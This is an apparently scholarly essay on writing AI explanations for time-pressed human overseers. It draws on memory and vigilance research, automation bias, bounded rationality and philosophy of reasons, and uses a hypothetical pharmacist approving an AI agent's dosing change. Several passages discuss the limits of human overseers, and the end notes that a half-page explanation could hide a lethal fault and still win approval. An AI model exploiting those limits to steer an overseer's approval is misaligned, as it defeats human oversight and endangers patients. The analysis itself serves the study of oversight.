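# Designing AI explanations for human overseers with limited cognitive capacity

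## Overseers, explanations and the limits of human thinking

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people judge what AI systems produce or do, with the power to correct, reject or stop it. Most of these people cannot review everything themselves, so they rely on explanations such as summaries, arguments and test results, often written by the AI system itself. Human readers have little time, can hold only a few things in mind at once and make some predictable mistakes. Designing explanations for them is partly a matter for computer science and psychology, but it also raises the philosophical question of whether a good reason has to be one that its recipient can follow.

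### Who oversees AI systems, and when

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as at least one person supervising a system, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. The person may step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision afterwards, or adjust the system to improve later results. An overseer in this sense is anyone who judges an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct, reject or stop them.

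Oversight can begin in training. Developers of language models pay people to compare pairs of answers and use their preferences to adjust the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training passes that preference on to the model. Once a system is in use, the overseer's job is often to approve its actions. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or sending messages) may need a person's consent before they take certain actions. Auditors later check logs and results, usually a sample of them, for what went wrong. They have more time than someone at an approval screen, but they cannot reverse harmful actions such as giving a patient the wrong dose of a medicine.

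Sterz and colleagues name four conditions that overseers must meet for oversight to reduce risk. Overseers need causal power, meaning that their intervention changes something, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see when and how to act. They also need self-control and intentions that fit the job. Explanations bear mainly on epistemic access. In their view, an overseer can be ignorant of parts of the situation and still know enough to avert the harm. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge is enough, and much of the disagreement about explanations is about this question.

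### A pharmacist with ten minutes

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes a change to the software that calculates drug doses in a hospital. Its full justification has 200 steps, some about pharmacology and some about code, and one wrong step could make the change dangerous. A pharmacist has ten minutes to approve or reject the change.

An overseer with ten minutes to check 200 steps has three seconds for each, which leaves no time to think about how the steps fit together. Checking every pair of steps for contradictions would take 19,900 comparisons, or about five and a half hours at one second each.

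An explanation is anything an overseer receives, beyond the output itself, to help judge whether the output is good. This includes several things that are easily confused. The pharmacist might get an account of how the agent arrived at its proposal, including which records it read, what it tried first and which features of the data influenced the proposal. Sterz and colleagues mention log files and what-if analyses among the tools for this. Or she might get a justification, which gives reasons why the change is right, however the agent arrived at it. For example, a mathematician can guess a theorem on a hunch and prove it a year later; the proof justifies the theorem but doesn't describe the hunch. The pharmacist might also get evidence she can check herself, such as the old and new doses for twenty past patients beside the hospital's dosing table.

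An explanation can describe the agent's process, justify its proposal or provide evidence about it without doing the other two. An accurate account of the process may show that the agent copied a number from an unreliable web page, which leaves the proposal without a justification. A persuasive justification may have nothing to do with how the agent arrived at the proposal, much as people give fluent reasons for choices they made on impulse. And someone who knows nothing about the agent's process or reasons can still spot a bad change from twenty worked cases. For today's decision, the pharmacist mostly needs justification and evidence. The process matters more when she wonders whether to trust the agent with the next change, or whether it had some other aim in proposing this one.

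### How much a person can hold in mind

A person's cognitive capacity is the working memory, attention, time, knowledge and effort they can bring to a judgement. Psychologists have measured parts of it for seventy years, including working memory, the ability to keep information active while using it. Without rehearsal, information in working memory lasts only about 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

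The number seven comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which discussed an experiment in which people heard lists at one item per second and then repeated them. They managed about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable words. Miller was interested in how small this drop is. A word picked from a thousand carries roughly ten times the information of a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, a person who can repeat seven decimal digits should manage only two or three words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", the familiar units into which a person groups material, and hardly at all to how much each chunk contains.

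People form larger chunks with practice. A beginner in telegraphy hears separate dots and dashes, later hears letters, and eventually hears whole words and phrases. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practiced renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about forty digits.

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and partly a rhetorical device, and put the real limit at three to five chunks. The limit also varies with what is being remembered. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects results that range from about eight digits down to one or two shaded cubes.

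The way material is arranged may also affect how much it burdens a reader. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, showed people up to twelve items in sets, such as three colours followed by three shapes, and asked them to recall every set in order. When pauses separated the sets, people recalled an extra 2.77 items from the later sets for each item they lost from the first. Without the pauses, this ratio fell to 1.44, and when the experimenters scrambled the sets, the advantage disappeared. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan think that people quickly bind a set into a new chunk, set it aside, and keep only a pointer to it in the focus of attention. Coloured shapes are very different from the steps of an argument, so it would be rash to base the layout of the pharmacist's screen on this result.

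The pharmacist can hold only about four chunks in mind, so she can never consider the whole justification at once. If step 150 conflicts with an assumption made at step 12, she will probably miss it unless something on the page connects the two. Notes and a search function help, but using them takes some of her ten minutes.

### Attention and effort

Attention also fails over time. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call the ability to watch for rare but critical signals vigilance, and its decline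 the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

After seventy-five years, researchers still disagree about what declines. Tired watchers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may see as well as before but become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Klein and Feltmate add the possibility that people spend stretches of time not looking at all. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an exception, a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline. They also discuss the objection that the decrement is an artefact of making volunteers stare at dull displays, and answer that studies of automated driving and military monitoring find similar declines.

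This is a risk for someone who spends the afternoon watching an agent's log for one harmful command, but much less so for a pharmacist doing a single ten-minute review. People who approve requests all day face a related fatigue.

Even a short review takes mental effort that people would rather avoid. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid such effort. Volunteers practised a memory task in which letters appear one after another and the person must say whether each matches the letter a set number of places back. They then chose between repeating the easiest version (one place back) for a smaller sum and a harder version for $2. To avoid the four-back version, young adults would on average give up $1.02 of the $2, and older adults $1.60. Fear of doing badly does not seem to explain the result,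 because payment did not depend on scoring well and volunteers valued harder versions less even after the researchers adjusted for performance.

Many people avoid mental effort even when they would be almost as accurate on the harder task. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found that participants chose the less demanding of two tasks 65% of the time, although they were right on 93% of trials in the harder task and 95% in the easier one. Participants with higher IQs tended to avoid effort more. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it gives no reason to expect that more intelligent overseers would read more of the 200 steps.

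### Missing expertise and predictable errors

Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who notice a system's wrong diagnoses more readily when they know the disease well. Miller's idea of chunks may partly explain why expertise helps so much. To a pharmacist, a lowered dose for a patient with failing kidneys is a single familiar thought, and four such thoughts can hold a lot of information. A block of unfamiliar program code, however, is dozens of small pieces to the same pharmacist, who can therefore have ample capacity for the pharmacological steps of the justification and almost none for the software steps. A programmer would have the opposite problem.

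Averaging many people's judgments tends to cancel out random errors, but it does not remove systematic errors, which people make repeatedly in the same direction. Several of the biases that psychologists have described are systematic, and at least three of them matter for oversight.

Anchoring occurs when a value that a person sees before forming a judgement pulls the judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues write that a judge who first reads a computer's prediction that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending becomes more likely to rate the risk as high, because the prediction makes the judge selectively aware of information that agrees with it. The agent's estimate that the new doses are "99% safe" can anchor the pharmacist in the same way if it appears at the top of the screen.

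Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. It can occur even when there is no number on the screen. A pharmacist who has long suspected that the old software doses too high may read the steps in an explanation that support her suspicion and skim the rest.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's answer instead of looking for information oneself. It grows with the system's reliability and is partly reasonable, because turning to other work is a sensible use of time when a system has been right for months. Sterz and colleagues borrow the phrase "learned carelessness" for what can follow when nothing bad happens for a while. The result is overreliance, or accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. People also override correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too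 much.

Sterz and colleagues, following earlier critics, find it ironic that developers build many AI systems because human experts make mistakes, and then the same experts have to supervise those systems.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described the general idea behind these findings in the 1950s, before most of the measurements were made. He objected to economists' models of decisions, in which a rational agent lists every option, assigns a value and a probability to each outcome, and picks the best option. Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to do this. His alternative, bounded rationality, is an account of reasoning that includes the reasoner's limits.

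The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing with the search for an apartment. An optimiser would have to compare every apartment on the market and estimate, among other things, the chance that the second choice will still be free if the first falls through. A satisficer sets a standard for "good enough" and takes the first apartment that meets it. On a common reading, Simon meant satisficing as the standard by which to judge a limited agent, not as a poor substitute for optimising, so someone who satisfices has made no mistake. Philosophers dispute whether limits should lower the standard in this way.

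The pharmacist has to satisfice, reading until she has seen enough and then deciding. Critics of Simon point out that choosing the threshold for "enough" can be as hard as the problem it was meant to simplify, and a buyer who sets it too low will take the first car on the lot. The explanation strongly affects when the pharmacist stops reading, since a smoothly written half page may satisfy her sooner than it should.

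Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out 29 directions for technical work. It groups explainability, AI-assisted deliberation and models of bounded rationality under one heading, a single person's comprehension of a single AI system.

A reader who had unlimited time and memory and made no mistakes would lose nothing by getting all 200 steps, and might lose a great deal if one were missing. For the pharmacist, the complete text is barely an explanation. She can use half a page, but whoever writes it decides which steps she never sees, and the faulty one may be among them. Should the agent's designers have it write for this pharmacist, or for someone who could work through all 200 steps without error?

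## Ideal reasoners and limited ones

Philosophers have long imagined an ideal reasoner who has full information, unlimited time and memory, and makes no errors. Such a reasoner could work through all 200 steps. Philosophers have used this idea mostly to explain what is good for people or what they have reason to do, and whether anyone should write explanations for such a reader depends partly on that purpose.

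### The better-informed self

A person can want something that is bad for her. In an example from a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because she mistakes it for water. To avoid this problem, we could define a person's good as what she would want if she knew all the facts, an idea that goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. But full knowledge also changes what a person needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, while her fully informed counterpart already knows and so has no wish to look it up.

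Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, and in 1986 Peter Railton proposed a version of the theory to avoid it. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's own mind, body, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. The result is A+. A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want, supposing A+ were back in A's position. What A+ wants for herself doesn't matter, so A+ can still want A to look up the film times.

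Michael Smith applies the idea to reasons for action in general. On his theory, as Derek Baker explains in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, a person has most reason to do what her omniscient and perfectly rational counterpart would do, or would advise her to do. Smith imagines the ideal self in one possible world considering the limited self in another. Because the adviser is the same person without her defects, the advice is supposed to have an authority over her that a wise stranger's preferences would lack.

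### Can there be such an adviser?

David Sobel raised four objections in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. One is that people's outlooks change, so idealising the same woman at thirty and at sixty may produce two advisers who disagree. Choosing one over the other seems arbitrary, and averaging the two requires a way to weigh one outlook against the other.

The next two objections concern experience. Sobel thinks a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias her experience of another. The best remedy he can find is an adviser who lives each life in turn, loses her memory after each, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and the procedure might drive her insane. Even a sane adviser, accustomed to perfection, might decide that her limited counterpart would be better off dead,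 as someone might despair of her own life after a severe brain injury. That judgement would reflect the contrast between the two lives more than the value of the limited one.

Connie Rosati's objections, published a year later, concern the ideal adviser's authority and coherence. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to grasp how this hurts them. If the woman has none, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity to them. Each takes a certain kind of person, and an adviser who could become either kind might have no settled personality on which to base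 a preference between the two lives.

Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has shown the adviser to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only to *full* information. Rosati might accept an account that appealed to everything a person is *capable* of knowing. This would be a moderate idealisation, which imagines a person reasoning somewhat better than they do but still within human limits. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus defends a middle position of this kind. Rosati also objects that full-information theories tie people to their current motives and ignore their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals are among the motives.

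Baker's own objection is that an omniscient agent could not deliberate. An omniscient being knows every event that will occur, including her own actions, so she has nothing left to decide.

This claim is too broad, since people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Baker therefore restricts it to certainty that does not rest on the agent's own deliberation, such as certainty based on complete knowledge of her brain and the laws of nature. An omniscient agent would have that kind of certainty about everything she does. She could not rationally give it up, since she knows that any contrary evidence is misleading. She also could not decide, while perfectly rational, to do something she is certain she will not do. So she cannot decide on any alternative, and an alternative she cannot decide on is not in her power. Baker writes the result as p → □₀p, meaning that if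 she will do p, then p holds in every future still open to her, so she has to reason like a fatalist.

One reply is that a perfect agent doesn't need to deliberate, because deliberation only corrects mistakes and she makes none. Baker thinks Smith cannot say this, since on Smith's view the ideal agent's desires count as rational because they would survive well-informed critical reflection, which is a form of deliberation. Another possible reply is that the agent could set aside what she knows about her future while she reasons. People sensibly do this with irrelevant or misleading information, as when a teacher ignores a student's taste in music while grading. But Smith's theory is supposed to define the right answer as whatever fully informed reasoning yields, so he has no independent standard for calling any of that information misleading.

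A defender could also settle for a nearly perfect agent. Baker objects that an agent can fall just short of perfection in several ways. She could be ignorant of her own future, lack control over her motives, or deliberate despite what she knows, and these versions might give different advice. Baker limits his conclusion to theories that try to explain all practical reasons in this way, and leaves open whether it also damages Railton's narrower account of a person's good.

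### The measure and the addressee

An ideal reasoner, who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes, can serve as the standard for the right verdict or as the intended reader of an explanation. In the first use, the pharmacist ought to reject the dosing change if an ideal reasoner who shared her aims would reject it. In the second, an explanation is good if it would satisfy a reader without limits.

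An ideal reasoner can be the standard for correct conclusions without being the intended reader of an explanation. The right total for a column of figures is the one an errorless adder would reach. A teacher can accept this and still write out every carried digit for an eight-year-old, though an errorless adder wouldn't need the working.

Railton's theory itself supports the same conclusion. A+ takes A's ignorance and slowness into account when advising A, which is why the film times matter. If the pharmacist had ten minutes to read, the pharmacist's ideal self would recommend whatever would help most in that time. That might well be the twenty worked cases, and is very unlikely to be 200 steps at three seconds each.

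Most objections to ideal advisers also do little to weaken the measure in a case like this one. Sobel and Rosati worry about comparing whole lives and which version of a person has authority over the others, but whether a dose will injure a patient with failing kidneys does not depend on anyone's outlook. Baker's argument depends on an agent knowing all her own future choices, but a perfect judge of the dosing software needs to know only pharmacology and code.

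David Enoch's objection to these theories helps explain the difference. As Sobel (2009) reports in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Enoch compares idealising a person's desires to checking the batteries in a watch. Checking makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. Enoch concludes that theorists who think our desires make things good for us have no reason to idealise those desires first.

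Sobel answers with the example of a careful ice cream tester, who cleans her palate between flavours so that her preference responds to what each one is really like. This is a reason to inform desires even if no flavour is best independently of what people desire. The reply seems fair for ice cream, but the dosing case does not require it. The software is safe or unsafe whatever the pharmacist concludes, and Enoch does not object to improving a judge who is trying to discover that kind of fact.

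Some philosophers would resist such a clean separation. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines that a man's fully informed self has undergone a religious conversion, which the information permits but does not require, and now wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks this desire cannot settle what is good for the man, because advice that nobody could justify to him even in principle is an imposition. On this view, what the ideal self can justify to the actual person limits what counts as the right verdict, so the measure depends partly on the addressee.

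Shemmer's condition is fairly weak, however, because the person need not follow the justification himself if somebody he reasonably trusts could follow it. A pharmacist who relied on a good programmer for the software steps would meet it. Shemmer also concedes that his version of Railton's theory clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being, and concludes that either the theory or the intuitions must be given up. His condition matters most where full information leaves more than one reasonable choice open, as with religious conversion. It matters less where full information shows that a dose is lethal, because the dose is lethal whether or not anyone can get the pharmacist to see why.

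### Ought implies can

An ideal measure for verdicts does not settle how a person with limited cognitive capacity ought to reason. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. If this principle applies to thinking, people may have no duty to meet some familiar standards of reasoning, because they are unable to meet them.

Christopher Cherniak's example is the rule against holding inconsistent beliefs. To test 140 logically independent beliefs by brute force, a person would have to check every combination of true and false, about 1.4 × 10⁴² (2¹⁴⁰) in all. A very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes 2¹⁴⁰ as the number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. Checking pairs isn't enough, because three claims can be inconsistent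 together even when any two of them are compatible. So even a pharmacist who compared all 19,900 pairs of steps could miss a contradiction.

Some philosophers dismiss such limits as irrelevant to the standard, while others build them into it. Those who dismiss them often appeal to physics, where introductory models leave out friction and still show how force and mass are related. On their view, ideal agents have no inconsistent beliefs, and people should come as close to this as they can. One problem with the comparison is that physicists later add friction and consider the resulting model better, whereas many philosophers treat their ideal as final. Coming closer to an ideal also takes time. Each further pair of steps the pharmacist compares leaves her less time for the worked cases, so partly imitating a perfect checker could leave her worse off than using a different method.

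Theorists who take cognitive limits into account may revise the standard for good reasoning, or they may keep it and use the limits to show that people fall short. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, favours revising it and distinguishes limits of ability from costs. Nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, because nobody is able to. A person can walk from Oxford to London, but this may be irrational when there is a train. The principle that "ought implies can" rules out only the duty to lift the boulder. By the same principle, the pharmacist has no duty to check 2¹⁴⁰ combinations. But she could presumably read all 200 steps if she cancelled the rest of her week, so only an argument about costs shows that she should not.

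Thorstad gives a further reason to use heuristics, or rules of thumb that rely on only part of the available evidence. In some circumstances they are more accurate than complicated methods, because those methods fit accidental features of past cases. So a heuristic can be the better choice even for someone with time to spare.

Thorstad leaves open how deeply he disagrees with defenders of ideal rationality. The two sides may be making compatible assessments, as when a coach says that a child ran well but slowly. Or there may be only one kind of rationality, which takes human limits into account. Thorstad leans towards this second view.

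### Reasoning under scarcity

Jennifer Morton argued in 2017 that norms of reasoning should depend on people's circumstances as well as their cognitive capacities. Sampson (2022), replying to her in *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?*, describes her example of Herb, who borrows at exorbitant interest month after month. Herb knows he could get out of debt by claiming a tax credit, giving up lattes and avoiding parking tickets, and he would rather be out of debt. Most theorists would call him irrational, but Morton does not, because he reasons in a short-term way that usually serves people well when they have few resources.

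In one of the experiments she relies on, researchers tested 464 sugarcane farmers in rural India before the harvest, when they were poor, and after it, when they had money. Before the harvest, the farmers solved fewer reasoning puzzles, and were slower and made more mistakes on a test of mental control, even after the researchers allowed for nutrition, stress and fatigue. In another experiment, people played Angry Blueberries, a game of launching fruit at targets. Players with few shots used each one more efficiently, starting with the first. They also borrowed more shots from later rounds, often to their own disadvantage.

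Morton concludes that an agent should use the norms that reliably achieve her ends in the contexts where she regularly finds herself. Sampson defends Ideal Rationality, on which she should use the norms that she reasonably believes will best achieve her ends. Both views take the agent's cognitive capacities into account, so even Sampson's ideal reasoner is far from omniscient. Morton and Sampson disagree about someone like Herb, who knows that a habit that usually works is failing him now.

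Sampson's main reply is that scarcity makes people act irrationally, because worry about food and rent uses up the attention that good planning needs. Morton is wary of dismissing poor people's deliberation with a label devised by comfortable philosophers. Sampson answers that calling an action irrational does not mean blaming anyone for it, and that people in hard conditions deserve little or no blame. He also thinks Morton relies on dubious assumptions about how well people under scarcity can switch between short-term and long-term reasoning.

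The farmers' results fit Sampson's account at least as well as Morton's, since they show people doing worse on the tests. The blueberry players' efficiency gives Morton more support, because it suggests that short-term focus has advantages. But we can hardly learn from the experiments whether to judge a habit by its usual results or by its results in a particular case. For Herb, who knows exactly what would help, Sampson's verdict is easier to believe.

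Sampson's other, weaker proposal is that when people *habitually* act against their declared goals, their preferences may have changed, in which case they are not irrational. This oddly implies that the more regularly a person defeats her own aims, the less irrational she is. The proposal also does not fit Herb, who by stipulation still prefers to be out of debt.

Sampson says that if Morton is right, poverty agencies should redesign their incentives so that people under scarcity can respond to them rationally. If Sampson's own view is right, he says, agencies should look for the causes of irrational behaviour and help people do better by their own standards. A shorter tax form could make sense on either view.

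### Deciding how much to think

If a person with limited cognitive capacity should not think everything through, she has to decide when to stop, which is hard to do without more thinking. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses this regress and a puzzle about whether it can be rational to act irrationally.

Suppose a traveller satisfices by booking the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This method is sensible, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one near her price limit. She seems to have chosen badly by a good method. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberating isn't worth the effort, a conclusion most philosophers would like to avoid.

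The regress begins with a decision such as how much to save for retirement. A realistic account of the problem includes choosing how to make that decision. The account then seems to need to include choosing how to choose a method, and so on, with each level taking more effort to think through than the one below.

Herbert Simon argued that behaviour is rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which would resolve the puzzle by making the traveller's booking rational. Thorstad objects that this treats the result as rational because the process behind it was, when the two can deserve different verdicts. For example, if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many intelligent people say the ball costs ten cents, though the answer is five. It may well be reasonable to rely on quick intuition for most small sums without checking it, but the belief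 that the ball costs ten cents is still a bad one, and so was the reasoning that led to it.

Another answer is to accept satisficing as the standard for actions. Thorstad gives a counterexample from Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more without delay or added risk. It is hard to see how turning down the extra money could be rational. Satisficing also doesn't stop the regress, because of the familiar difficulty of choosing the threshold.

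Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, by the standard of doing best. One way to measure this is expected utility, the average value of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a method of choosing is rational if no other method does. The time and effort of thinking count only when comparing methods. Suppose that comparing every hotel would, on average, find a room worth $30 more to the traveller but would take an evening she values at $50. Her quick rule is then the better method by $20, even though it may leave her with the wrong room. If it does, her method is still rational although her booking is not, which is consistent because the two are judged separately.

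The regress loses much of its force on this view. What to do, how to decide, and perhaps how to choose a way of deciding are separate questions, and each can be answered without first answering the others. People face only the levels at which they have real options, and at very high levels the best amount of deliberation is probably none. Thorstad adds that people may manage their own thinking largely by feelings that arise while they think, without a theory of it. That makes the account something people could follow, but such feelings are a poor guide for the pharmacist when an explanation is smoothly written.

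One of Thorstad's arguments for keeping the high standard is weaker. He describes a mother, busy and short of money, who sensibly attends to immediate needs, borrows too much as a result, and loses the family's home. He argues that her borrowing must have been irrational because her family can blame her for it. Anyone who agrees with Sampson that hard conditions remove most of the blame will doubt that premise. The way people respond to correction is better evidence for Thorstad's view. Someone who answers ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem, then learns that the ball costs five, may defend having answered quickly but will not keep defending the answer.

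Thorstad also wants assessment to give at least as much weight to how people decide as to what they choose. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own irrational choices, and of nothing else, would reject the mother's claim to be rehoused if they judged only her loan, but accept it if they judged how she divided her attention. If the pharmacist spends her ten minutes on the worked cases and approves a change whose fault was plain at step 150, Thorstad can call the approval a mistake but the review rational.

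## Whether a reason must be within reach of the person it is for

The fault at step 150 counts against the dosing change whether or not the pharmacist reads that far. It is less clear whether the fault gives her a reason to reject the change if she has no way of finding it in ten minutes. Many philosophers think that a consideration is a reason for someone only if she could reach it and act on it through good deliberation. The implications for explanations depend on what "could" means, and some of these philosophers use it in a surprisingly weak sense.

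### Reasons as premises

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, as a friend's pain counts in favour of fetching a doctor. In *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Robertson describes a common thesis that you have a normative reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. Mark Schroeder proposed a similar principle, the Deliberative Constraint, on which a person's reasons are the kinds of thing she ought to pay attention to when she deliberates.

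Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, borrows Schroeder's label and defends a more careful version. Her title alludes to "government house utilitarianism", Bernard Williams's name for the view that ordinary people should often ignore the facts that ultimately justify their actions. A government house reason would count in favour of a person doing something, perhaps decisively, even though good deliberation would never take it into account. Paakkunainen argues that no important reason is like this, because reasons are premises in good practical reasoning.

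On her version, a fact is a reason of a certain strength for someone only if that person could deliberate well in their situation while giving it that much weight and without relying on false beliefs. The deliberation can be very quick. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has responded to a reason, even if she did not think in words. Good deliberation can skip minor reasons, but someone who chose between two spouses solely because one marriage would leave her a dollar richer would not be deliberating well.

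Constraints of this kind can easily be trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives an example: anyone who has a reason to do something would be motivated to do it if she were motivated to do everything she has reason to do. Paakkunainen's version is close to trivial too, since for her deliberating well includes giving reasons the weight they really have. She replies that her claim could still be false, because there might be reasons from which nobody could deliberate well. Some philosophers think they have found such reasons.

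### When thinking about a reason defeats it

In Schroeder's example, Nate hates all parties except successful surprise parties in his honour, and one is waiting for him at home. That seems to be a reason for him to go home, but if he learns of it, the surprise fails and the reason disappears. In another case, a man's delusion that he is James Bond is an excellent reason for him to see a psychiatrist, but if he could act on the fact that he is deluded, he would no longer be deluded.

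Paakkunainen doubts that these cases show what they seem to. The waiting party may be a reason for Nate's friends to urge him home, or it may explain why going home would be good for him, without being a reason he himself should act on. He can learn and act on a related fact, that he would be glad if he went, without spoiling the surprise. This is a good reply, because a friend who wanted to help Nate would tell him that fact.

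Julia Markovits describes cases in which a person can think about a reason but would do better not to. When Captain Sullenberger landed a plane without working engines on the Hudson River, he was concentrating on the landing, not specifically on his passengers, and presumably landed better as a result. Paakkunainen answers that the passengers' lives were his reason to attempt the landing, while facts about the aircraft were his reasons for each movement of the controls. Similarly, the danger to patients is the pharmacist's reason to review carefully, but during the review she should be thinking about doses.

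Kindness is the case that worries Paakkunainen most. The fact that an act would be kind seems to be an important reason to do it, but kind people usually think about what somebody needs, and hardly at all about how kind it would be to help. She allows that they can notice in passing that helping would be kind. She also points out that many reasons overlap. A person may have reason to visit her mother because her mother is sick, has pneumonia, or will need care, and it would be a mistake to count these as three separate reasons. Good deliberation can start from any of them if it leads to the right action.

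If one fact can stand in for a cluster of others, as this last concession allows, the pharmacist can deliberate well without seeing every fact that bears on the decision. "This doubles the dose for patients with failing kidneys" may be a sufficient premise for her, even if it took forty steps of code analysis to establish.

### What we can fairly expect of people

Paakkunainen's positive argument starts from the idea that decisive reasons can place demands on people. If someone faces a demand to steer left, it must be reasonable, at least under some conditions, to expect her to do so, and fair to criticise her if she fails without an excuse. So there must be some condition she could be in that would equip her to steer left. That condition has to involve responding to reasons. An involuntary twitch of the arm at the right moment is not enough, because nobody criticises people for failing to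 twitch, just as nobody criticises rocks or infants for what they fail to do. Paakkunainen thinks the best candidate is deliberating well from the reasons themselves.

One objection is that people often do better by following a rule of thumb that ignores the underlying reasons. Paakkunainen accepts this, but says it is true only because people are unlikely to deliberate well. If they did, she argues, they would be better equipped than they are with a rule of thumb, which sometimes leads even a person who follows it perfectly to the wrong action. Her reply defends the argument about what reasons are, but it is much less useful to someone writing for a tired reader, because the writer needs to know which kind of thinking the reader is likely to manage.

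Paakkunainen also denies that a good adviser can replace a person's own ability to deliberate. If an adviser gets the answer wrong and the person could not have found the right one herself, even in principle, we cannot fairly criticise her, and the supposed demand no longer applies. If a correct adviser could restore the demand, the person's reasons would depend on her luck in advisers, which Paakkunainen finds odd.

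Paakkunainen uses "could" to mean only that the deliberation is metaphysically possible for a minimally rational person in that situation. It need not be likely, or even psychologically possible. She also holds that blameless ignorance of the facts excuses a person without removing her reasons. So the fault at step 150 is a reason for the pharmacist to reject the change even if she can't find it in ten minutes, and she has a good excuse for missing it. Understood this way, the Deliberative Constraint rules out reasons that nobody could use but gives almost no grounds for objecting to burying a reason in 200 steps.

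Paakkunainen leaves room for stronger requirements. She notes that it would be strange to criticise someone for failing to swim the English Channel for a charity prize when success was physically possible but extremely unlikely. She also confines her argument to reasons for action and doubts that a similar one works for reasons for belief. This limits how far her argument applies to overseers, because much of what they need is reason to believe that an output is good or bad.

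Williams defended one of the stronger requirements, known as internalism about reasons. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. Sound deliberation cannot rely on false beliefs, so someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in her glass if it is petrol, however sure she is that it's gin.

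This kind of correction fits awkwardly with how people actually decide. Mason (2013) observes in *Practical reasons* that normal human limitations often force people to act on flawed information or reasoning, and that they sometimes get things wrong even when they reason as well as they can. An internalist must therefore choose which deliberation determines a person's reasons. Her own best efforts will build some of her mistakes into those reasons, while corrected deliberation may give her reasons that no effort of hers would uncover.

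### A respectable amount of reasoning

Gerald Gaus proposes moderate idealisation to avoid both results. By his definition, which Taylor quotes in *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, a person has a sufficient reason to believe or do something if and only if she arrived at it by following the norms of good reasoning and would not discover any defeaters through a "respectable amount" of reasoning. A defeater is a consideration that undermines or overrides the reason. Gaus's example is Aristotle, who had no reason to accept particle physics. The theory is true, but Aristotle could not have understood the facts that support it, so he could never have seen them as justifying anything.

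For Gaus, the reasons a person *has* depend on her justified beliefs. As Taylor explains, the drinker who justifiably believes the petrol is gin therefore has a reason to sip it. Similarly, if a half-page explanation hides the fault in the dosing software so well that a respectable amount of reasoning would not reveal it, the pharmacist has a sufficient reason to approve. This seems fair to her, but it also means that an explanation can give an overseer a sufficient reason, in Gaus's sense, to approve something lethal.

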